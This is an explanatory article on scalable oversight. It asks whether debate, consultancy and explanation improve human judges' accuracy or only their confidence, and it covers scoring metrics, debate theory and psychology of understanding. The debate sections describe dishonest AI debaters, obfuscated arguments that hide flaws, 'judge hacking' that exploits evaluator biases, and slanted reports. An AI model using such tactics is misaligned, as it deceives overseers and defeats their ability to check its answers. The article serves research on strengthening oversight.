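# Does arguing with an AI make human overseers more accurate or just more confident?

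## What the question means and how accuracy and confidence are measured

Scalable oversight is the study of how people could supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they can. Developers commonly train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the kinds of outputs they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training rewards answers that merely sound true. Some proposals therefore have raters read the AI's explanation, question or argue with the AI, or watch a second AI argue the other side.

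Arguing with an AI might make a person better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it might only make them more confident and more willing to agree. The person can't easily tell which has happened, and some of the usual statistics don't distinguish the two, so it is important to be precise about what each statistic measures.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put people in roughly the position of someone with no medical training who must accept or reject an AI's answer to a question about surgery. Each question was about surgery, contract law, evidence law or the invented language Lojban, and had two possible answers, one of them right. Participants first gave their own guess as a probability, then interacted with the AI and gave a probability again. They knew only that the AI was usually but not always right (the actual rate was 75%).

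In these experiments, a person, or in some studies a weaker AI model, acts as the judge, standing in for an overseer. The judge decides whether an answer is right and how confident to be in that decision. Confidence matters because an overseer who is unsure can consult an expert, such as a surgeon, or hold the answer back, but one who is confident and wrong will do neither.

### The formats

The simplest format gives the judge only the AI's answer. A written explanation adds the AI's reasons, which the judge can read but not question. In a conversation, the judge can also ask for definitions, rephrase the question, or start over to see whether the AI gives the same answer. In a dispute, the judge tells the AI that it is wrong and says why, and the AI either defends its answer or gives way. A drawback of disputes is that the answer being judged can change under pressure, whether or not the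 pressure is justified.

Consultancy is a more artificial arrangement, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses as a baseline for debate. One expert, human or AI, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. The consultant must defend a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, so the consultant's support for an answer is by itself no evidence that it is correct. The design deliberately imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, an adviser who argues for an answer with full skill whether or not it is true.

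In open consultancy the AI argues for the answer it prefers, so the advice the judge hears is right as often as the AI is. This is much closer to how people use chatbots. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran ordinary consultancies for both answers to every question, then counted as open consultancies those in which the assigned answer matched the one the AI gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues note that Fabien Roger, who coined the term in 2024, had a stricter sense in mind, in which developers have trained the AI to make its chosen answer convincing. Such an AI's advice would be harder to judge than an off-the-shelf model's, and neither of these studies used one.

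In debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers before a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters write at the same time for three rounds, each seeing only what the other wrote in earlier rounds, and the judge then picks an answer. In interactive debate, the judge may also comment or ask questions between rounds. Kenton and colleagues add open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the AI prefers and the other must defend the opposite one. All of these formats rely on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In many debate experiments, the debaters can also read a source text that the judge cannot. This information asymmetry makes the judge a non-expert by design.

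### Accuracy, confidence and the scores built on them

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. When judges report probabilities, a question usually counts as correct if the judge gave the right answer a probability above 50%.

Confidence is less straightforward to measure, because researchers ask for it in different ways. Michael and colleagues asked judges how likely each of the two answers was. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked for the probability that the AI's answer was correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) records a confidence rating on which 6 and 7 count as high. Such a rating can show whether more confident judges are right more often, but not whether a 6 is too high, because a 6 doesn't correspond to a specific probability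 of being right.

A probability does make such a claim. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: a calibrated judge is right on 70% of the answers held with 70% confidence. To draw it, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) sorts confidence ratings from 0 to 100% into bands, works out the accuracy within each band, and plots one against the other, once for the ratings before the exchange and once for those after it. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils such a plot down to the average distance from the diagonal. In the form that Steyvers and colleagues give, with $N$ judgements sorted into $M$ bands $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

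$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy within a band. The absolute value throws away the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.10 can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It also depends a little on where the bands fall; Michael and colleagues use bands ten percentage points wide.

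Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the judge had more confidence in a randomly drawn right answer than in a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties normally counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge can have perfect calibration but no discrimination, for example by saying "75%" about every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time.

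The Brier score mixes the two. It is the average squared distance between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of how to combine the verdicts of AI judges, uses the common form

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-z_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the judge gave to an answer and $z_i$ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A judge who says 70% and is right scores 0.09; one who says 70% and is wrong scores 0.49. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25 whatever happens.

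A little algebra shows what the score rewards. Suppose answers of some kind are right with frequency $q$, and the judge says $p$ about each of them. The average score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 \;=\; q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The last term penalizes the judge for misstating their confidence, and it is zero only when $p=q$. The judge therefore does best only by reporting an honest probability, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The other term, $q(1-q)$, shrinks as the judge gets better at discrimination, which means sorting answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

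Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable unless the papers use the same formula, though comparisons within a paper are unaffected. Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula added up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes, and some authors still do this, including Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. When there are two answers whose probabilities sum to one, the errors on both are equal, so counting both gives exactly double the score of counting one. Someone who always gives each answer a 50% chance then scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Recchia and colleagues report scores of 0.329 and 0.376 for two groups of participants. These are worse than always answering 50% if the formula counts one answer, but clearly better if it counts both.

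Some experiments use a logarithmic score instead. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour but ranked them on a leaderboard by $\log_2$ of the probability they had put on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Before the round penalty, a 50–50 verdict scores −1, while 95% on the wrong answer scores about −4.3.

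### Three judges

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI answers 100 questions and gets 75 right.

Judge A knows the AI's record, accepts every answer, and states 75% confidence each time. Judge B reads a fluent explanation with each answer, accepts them all, and states 95% confidence each time. Judge C catches 10 of the 25 errors, wrongly rejects 5 of the 75 right answers, and states 80% confidence in each decision to accept or reject.

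| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy where the AI is right | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Accuracy where the AI is wrong | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Brier score (one-answer form) | 0.1875 | 0.2275 | 0.16 |
| ECE of the judge's verdicts | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Only C provides any oversight, because A and B would have passed every one of the AI's mistakes. Yet C is only five percentage points more accurate than either of them, and A and C have the same ECE.

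The Brier score puts the three in a sensible order, but it improves more from B to A (0.04), where the judge only becomes less confident, than from A to C (0.0275), where the actual oversight happens. A better Brier score after an exchange with an AI may therefore mean that judges learned to spot errors, or only that they lowered their stated confidence. It can also accompany more deference to the AI. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, the group that deferred more got the better Brier score, which the researchers attributed partly to the AI being right on most questions.

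Discrimination does better, provided one measures it on the probability that the AI's answer is right. A and B give every answer the same probability, so their AUC is 0.5. C gives 80% to the answers C accepts and 20% to the ones C rejects, for an AUC of about 0.67. (On that footing C's calibration is no longer perfect, by the way. The AI was right on a third of the answers to which C gave 20%, and the ECE comes to 0.04. Whether a paper measures confidence in the judge's verdict or in the AI's answer can change the result.)

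### Why the AI's own record matters

The two middle rows of the table show the measures to look for in any study. A judge's over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is 100% for A and B and 60% for C. The opposite mistake is rejecting right answers, which C does in about 7% of cases. An exchange that makes people more agreeable raises over-reliance and lowers wrongful rejection, and these effects can cancel out in the overall average. Kenton et al. and Michael et al. both split some of their results by whether the AI or the consultant was on the right side. Without that split, an average is hard to interpret.

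Overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right, its base rate. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for the judge's accuracy where the AI is right and $w$ for the judge's accuracy where it is wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=b\,r+(1-b)\,w.$$

Pure deference means $r=1$ and $w=0$, so its accuracy is $b$. Deferring scores 50% in a consultancy, where the consultant is right half the time, and 75% where the AI is right three times in four. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies, the AI picked the right answer on between 71% and 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. An accuracy of 75% can therefore be well above what deference would score in one experiment and below it in another.

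Suppose judge C still accepts 93% of the AI's correct answers and catches 40% of its wrong ones, while the AI's accuracy changes. If the AI is right half the time, C scores 67%, against 50% for accepting every answer. If it is right three-quarters of the time, C scores 80% against 75%. If it is right 90% of the time, C scores 88%, which is worse than accepting every answer. The two approaches score the same when the AI is right about 86% of the time. Above that, C still catches four in ten errors, but errors are so rare that C's false alarms outnumber the catches, so an average that counts every mistake equally is higher without an overseer. If a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as it may in surgery, that average is the wrong measure.

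Fixing the consultant's accuracy at 50% gives researchers as many wrong cases as right ones. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 participants four questions, exactly one of which the AI had got wrong, so only a quarter of the judgements tested whether people could catch errors. But the fifty-fifty design is unrealistic. An AI told to argue for a falsehood may argue weakly, and its wrong answers fall on questions of every difficulty, whereas an AI that picks its own answers is wrong mostly on hard questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty is why their judges did worse against a wrong open consultant than against a wrong assigned one. When the AI picks its own answers, splitting results by whether it was right therefore partly splits them by difficulty too, so gullibility does not fully explain low accuracy on the AI's errors.

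Conversations also make accuracy harder to measure, because an AI may get a question wrong when asked directly and then argue for the right answer halfway through a chat. Recchia and colleagues classified each question by the AI's direct answer, recorded before the experiment, and found that the AI did sometimes switch. When it does, a judge who merely agrees with the AI can look good at detecting its errors.

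### What to compare the judge with

The most natural comparison is between the same judge before and after the exchange. This shows whether the exchange changed anything, but it is an easy test to pass. A non-expert who starts near 50% on contract law questions and then copies an AI that is right 75% of the time gains about 25 points without judging anything. The test is even easier when there is an information asymmetry, with the AI having read a text that the judge hasn't, because any quotation from the text will help.

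Comparing the judge with the AI alone is a more demanding test. If the judge and AI together can't beat the AI's own direct answers, the judge has on average added nothing. Even beating them doesn't prove that the judge can evaluate an argument. Recchia and colleagues point out that a person could do so by answering the questions they already know and deferring to the AI on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows.

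Researchers can also compare one format with another, but they have to hold other things equal. Michael and colleagues allowed a consultant twice as much text per round as each debater, so that judges had the same amount available to read in either format. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words. The result also depends on which format debate is compared with. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a win for debate over ordinary consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy is harder to beat, because the judge can do well just by agreeing with the consultant. Some studies add a low reference point, such as a group that works without any AI, or a high one, such as judges who can read the whole source text and so show roughly how well anyone could do.

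Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would go further and drop judge accuracy as the yardstick. They imagine a scheme, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. With a model that is mostly truthful this would score better than real oversight methods with weak judges, although it is the same as having no oversight. What they measure instead is how much better the AI fares by telling the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true one, and $p_F$ the probability the judge gives to it when the AI argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

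$$\text{ASD}=\log p_T-\log p_F .$$

If a judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The difference is zero for judges A and B, who believe the AI to the same degree whether it is honest or lying, however accurate the AI is. Measuring $p_F$ requires making the AI argue for the false answer, so the figure's reliability depends on how well the model lies when asked to.

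## Why argument could inform a judge and why it could mislead one

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. They noted that checking is often easier than doing. Someone who couldn't program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI could point out such a flaw. Its criticism might also be flawed, so the first AI should be able to reply, and the two should continue until they reach a disagreement the judge can settle.

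### The case for debate

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters each state an answer to the same question and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the debater who said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, whereas most later experiments force one of them to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a liar can expect to lose to an equally skilled opponent, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as a hypothesis that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

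"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now knows two relevant facts without hearing a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. A debate can be this short because it follows a single line of argument, and each debater has reason to pick the line on which the other is weakest.

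The mathematical version replaces the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class that computer scientists call P. If an AI supplies an answer for the judge to check, the pair can handle NP, the questions whose answers are quick to verify. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins if

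$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she can say something, $x$, that makes the judge side with her whatever Bob replies, $y$. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for all". With perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, which the judge has no time to count. She must also say how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until one number is left, after about 40 splits. The judge can then catch the false count by testing whether that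 number is prime and doing some addition.

This argument assumes that Bob can always tell which half is wrong and that the judge never makes a mistake at the end. The main objections to debate concern these two assumptions.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two search programs saw the whole picture, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels the programs picked. The program arguing for the wrong digit had to commit to it at the start; without that rule, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%. Neither program could fake a pixel, so the experiment tested selective evidence but not false statements.

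A follow-up, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added a consultancy with the same pixel budget. As the AIs grew more capable, a fixed judge became less accurate under consultancy and stayed about as accurate under debate. But debate was barely more accurate than pooling the judge's verdicts over random sets of pixels. The researchers concluded that the opponent mostly limited how far the other side could exploit the judge, and that the mechanism from complexity theory contributed little.

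### What rebuttal has to achieve

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers and is much simpler than published ones, such as the framework in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019). Each question has two answers, one true and one false. The case for the true answer looks strong to the judge 80% of the time, and the case for the false answer looks strong 60% of the time.

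Suppose first that the judge hears one side, chosen at random, accepts the answer if the case looks strong, and otherwise rejects it. The judge is right on 80% of the true cases and 40% of the false ones, which makes 60% overall. Now let the judge hear both sides, without rebuttal, choose the stronger case, and guess when the two look equally strong. The accuracy is again 60%. This is no coincidence. If true cases look strong with frequency $t$ and false ones with frequency $f$, both procedures give

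$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{t-f}{2}.$$

Rebuttal can therefore help only by widening the gap between $t$ and $f$.

| What the judge hears | True case looks strong | False case looks strong | Accuracy | Justified belief in a case that alone looks strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side, at random | 80% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Both sides, no rebuttal | 80% | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| Both sides, rebuttal exposes false cases | 80% | 30% | 75% | 90% |
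| Both sides, rebuttal damages both | 40% | 30% | 55% | 61% |

In the last row, rebuttal halves both frequencies. The true case's frequency falls by more percentage points than the false case's, so the judge is less accurate than with no rebuttal. If both fell by the same number of points, accuracy would stay at 60%.

The judge in the first row is careful enough to reject weak cases. A judge who deferred to the consultant would gain ten points from hearing both sides, before any rebuttal. *When does debate help a weak judge?* separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal by comparing full debates with opening statements alone.

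The last column of the table shows how confidence can come apart from accuracy. A judge who hears one strong case should ask how often a false case would have looked just as strong. The answer gives

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.6}\approx 57\%.$$

A judge who underestimates how often false cases sound strong, putting it at only 10% of the time, will be 89% confident in the answer. This judge accepts and rejects the same answers as one who estimates that rate correctly, and both are right 60% of the time. But the overconfident judge's Brier score is about 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the other judge, which is worse than always saying 50%. Similarly, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people's confidence rose after a consultancy while their accuracy didn't.

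Hearing both sides can help a judge know which verdicts to trust, even when it doesn't change overall accuracy. If the strengths of the two cases are independent, exactly one case looks strong on 44% of questions, and the judge can justifiably be 73% sure of the verdict on those. On the rest, the judge knows that the verdict is a guess. But a judge can also trust rebuttal too much. A judge who thinks rebuttal exposes false cases, when it actually damages both sides, will be 90% sure of a case that still looks strong when the other doesn't, but will be right 61% of the time.

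### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows where Alice's mistake is. Real debaters have limited computing power and may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, encountered this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They had remedies for several other tricks. For example, to counter debaters who make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning suits them, they introduced cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a few fatal errors that neither debater can locate.

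Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Standard tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, and the honest debater uses one. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors, picks some number X, and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these statements is false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. They can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

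Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that errors in such a proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. An honest argument could also run to around 30 claims with less than half of it laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim. Dishonest arguments are easy to build. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Eventually they are either defending something true or have accumulated enough false premises to support their answer, without ever needing to know which premises are false.

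Spot checks don't help much. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flawed step. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds nothing wrong. A flawed argument would pass this check 90% of the time, so the judge's belief that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to only about 53%. A judge who treats ten correct steps as strong evidence that the whole argument is sound will be badly overconfident.

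*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) partly addresses a problem with the 2018 scheme, in which the honest debater might have to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. In the new protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters still have to work through the whole argument that a human could check, which may be very long.

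The same three researchers addressed obfuscation directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, answers the question and breaks its case into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, but doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover then picks a sub-claim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down further. At each level, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the parts. If the two differ in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. The number of points at stake rises with each level, and at the last level a human verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities.

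Suppose the prover splits a false case into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator was off by only ten percentage points and the prover gets little reward. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, so obfuscation is no longer worthwhile even though nobody has found the flaw.

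The theorems show that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a lying prover can hold the prover's average payoff down to a level that depends on how often its answers are right. An honest prover can secure a minimum payoff if it knows the answers to all its sub-claims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if changing the probabilities of its sub-claims by up to some small amount $\epsilon$ changes the probability of its conclusion by less than $\epsilon$ (less than $\epsilon/2$ in the main theorem). Under these conditions, if the debaters reach the game's equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with a probability above $1-4\epsilon$.

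Stability is a demanding condition. If a conclusion needs all three of its sub-claims, and all three are true, an estimator that gives each a 90% chance will give the conclusion only 73%. Errors of 10 points have produced an error of 27. If the conclusion needs only two of the three, the error is less than three points. A chain of reasoning in which every link is essential therefore fails the condition, unless each link has enough independent evidence behind it. Evidence can look independent when it isn't, as when three news articles have copied one another. *Avoiding Obfuscation* leaves open how a human judge could tell the difference in general.

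The guarantee also concerns average payoffs over many debates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that the judge's payoffs push the debaters towards correct answers, not that the judge can tell who is right on every question. The theorems therefore don't show that reading one of these debates should make a person more confident. The reader's grounds for confidence would be the training process, where a high average payoff for the prover indicates that it has learned to answer correctly.

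### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

The other assumption is that the judge gets the last, simple step right. Irving and colleagues doubted this themselves in 2018. People have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may never change the judge's mind, especially if his argument relies on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Judges may also lose track of a long debate, or stay persuaded by one moving point after seeing that the same debater's other point was misleading. Conclusions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence are also hard to settle by debate, because a debate follows only one line of argument.

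In their 2019 essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that only experiments on people could settle whether human judges are good enough. They added that these experiments could begin before the AIs were ready, with people taking the place of the AI debaters.

Irving and colleagues had already listed some remedies in their 2018 paper. Researchers could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to the better ones, train judges, or identify the kinds of question people can't judge and leave those aside. They also suggested asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate hasn't worked. This test doesn't detect judges who have settled firmly on the wrong answer.

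Systematic errors by judges matter more than random ones because they recur every time, while random errors can be reduced by asking again or asking someone else. In "judge hacking", an AI learns to exploit the biases of whoever is judging it. Carro and colleagues report that Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in a 2026 paper on judge hacking that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied judges might reduce the danger.

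One reply is to design a debate that tolerates some human errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human verdict with any verdict he likes on up to that fraction of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up even if the errors fell where they would damage it most.

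The difficulty is deciding which set of questions $\epsilon$ is a fraction of. People might be right about 99% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters choose which claims reach the judge and could end up drawing nearly all of them from the other 1%. A judge's record on ordinary questions would then be very weak evidence of their accuracy in debates. A commenter on Irving's post pointed out that $\epsilon$ is also hard to measure when there are no known right answers to compare people's answers with.

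Juries face the same difficulty. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right about a claim, a jury of three is right 35% of the time and a jury of seven 29%. A larger jury is more likely to reach the answer its members already lean towards, so debaters who steer towards common misconceptions would do better against a larger jury. Variety helps to the extent that jurors are wrong about different things, because fewer claims can then mislead most of them at once. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighting votes by confidence gave the most accurate results for human judges, but the debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't seek out claims that the whole jury would get wrong.

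Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may come away with a slanted view of something else, because a debater can usually choose among many true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom in the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities that need to be only approximately right. The debater can shade all of them slightly in one direction without losing. Each report then carries a little information about some unrelated matter, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The model measures how much the transcript reveals, not whether a person would draw a false conclusion from it. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose checking the reports over several rounds at a time, which would expose a persistent slant but give the judge more work.

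## Psychology experiments on the feeling of understanding

A judge can also be overconfident because they think they understand a subject better than they do. Psychologists have studied one form of this since 2002, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate their understanding of how things work. The illusion matters for oversight because a judge who feels they have followed an AI's explanation has less reason to keep checking it.

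### Writing out how a zipper works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the illusion in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of who is most prone to it, describes their method. Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before.

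The first participants were Yale students, but younger and less educated people also overrated their understanding, according to Skeptophilia's blog post *the illusion of understanding* (2015). Warning people that they would have to explain reduced the drop in their ratings but didn't eliminate it, so the first ratings weren't just careless.

The drop was also larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), which suggests that people don't overrate all their knowledge equally. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four likely reasons. People overestimate how much they remember of things they have seen. If they can name the parts of a device, they assume they know how the parts work. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether you can name the capital of Peru. Most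 people rarely have to explain a mechanism, so they don't find out that they can't.

Part of the drop may come from how people interpret the word "understand". When someone with a new Bluetooth speaker asks how it works, they usually want to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* uses this example to argue that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who rates their understanding of zippers a 6 may be thinking of doing up a coat. Once they have to explain how the teeth lock together, they realize the question was about the mechanism, and they rate their understanding of that instead.

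### Explaining one thing and doubting another

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested the usual account of the illusion, in which trying to explain a thing reveals the gaps in your knowledge of that thing. Participants in the United States and Canada, recruited through Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small tasks), each rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again.

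The second and third experiments added a control group, who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Their instructions also defined understanding as the ability to give a complete chain of causes, so that the meaning of the scale wouldn't shift halfway through. The first two experiments asked only about mechanical devices, while the third also asked about snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. The average ratings before and after were as follows.

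| Experiment | The thing explained | The five other things | All six things, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | no such group |
| 2 (327 people) | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3 (264 people) | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People who had tried to explain how a zipper works also felt they knew less about helicopters and, in the third experiment, about snow. The drop was at least as large for things they hadn't explained as for the thing they had. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that it was larger, because the pattern varied from item to item.

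The control group's ratings fell too. On a seven-point scale, the explaining group's ratings of the thing they explained fell 0.17 points more than the control group's in the second experiment, and only 0.06 points more in the third. Their ratings of the other things fell about a quarter of a point more in both experiments. The explaining groups were smaller than the copying groups, which suggests that some people quit when they saw they would have to write an explanation. If the less reflective people quit, the effect of explaining would look bigger than it is. Meyers and colleagues doubt this, because the effect was smaller in the third experiment, where the group sizes were more unequal.

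A drop in confidence would help a judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones only if it were largest where the judge understands least. A judge who becomes equally less sure of every answer catches no more errors.

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, extends earlier work on the illusion of understanding to six experiments and uses ChatGPT to grade the explanations people wrote. People whose explanations fell furthest short of their first rating of their own understanding also lowered that rating more, but only for the thing they had explained. The thesis concludes that failing to explain something makes people notice the specific gaps in their understanding and also feel less knowledgeable about most other things for a while.

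The thesis also complicates the original comparison between kinds of knowledge. People showed no illusion for common procedures, as Rozenblit and Keil had found, but they did show one for familiar film plots. When the list of things to rate mixed procedures with the usual items, the illusion disappeared altogether. This suggests that writing an explanation does not reliably reveal ignorance, and that the other items on the list seem to affect the result too.

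### Does feeling ignorant change people's minds?

Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman (2013) applied the method to political policies. They hypothesized that people hold polarized views partly because they have oversimplified ideas of how policies work (abstract quoted in Kling, *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*). After people were asked to explain in detail how a policy would bring about its effects, they rated their understanding lower and expressed more moderate attitudes. Neither happened when people instead listed their reasons for favouring or opposing the policy.

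The drop in felt understanding has held up better than the shift toward more moderate political positions. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three attempts to replicate the 2013 experiments, using analysis plans they had published in advance. People again felt they understood the policies less after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate.

Feeling ignorant might make people harder to persuade. The Decision Lab's *Why do we think we understand the world* describes a student study in which some people explained a policy and others did a neutral task, such as describing their morning routine. Everyone then read a persuasive argument for the opposite view. Those who had explained the policy rated their understanding lower, yet were less likely to change their position. This is weak evidence, because it is a single study and The Decision Lab, a consultancy,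 summarizes it only briefly.

An earlier experiment by Meyers and colleagues suggests that the source of the argument matters. After failing to explain an economic issue, people moved their opinions further towards a consensus of economists than towards a consensus of ordinary members of the public. People who weren't asked to explain anything didn't show this difference. Failing to explain how a helicopter works had the same effect as failing to explain trade. Deferring to economists is often sensible, but if people treat an AI as the expert, making them aware of their own ignorance could increase over-reliance.

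### Looking things up

Easy access to information can also make people feel more knowledgeable. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil ran nine experiments on this in 2015. Half of the participants searched the internet for answers to questions such as why the moon has phases, while the other half received the answers a search would have found. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. In a summary of the experiments, Fisher reports that the people who had searched rated themselves higher.

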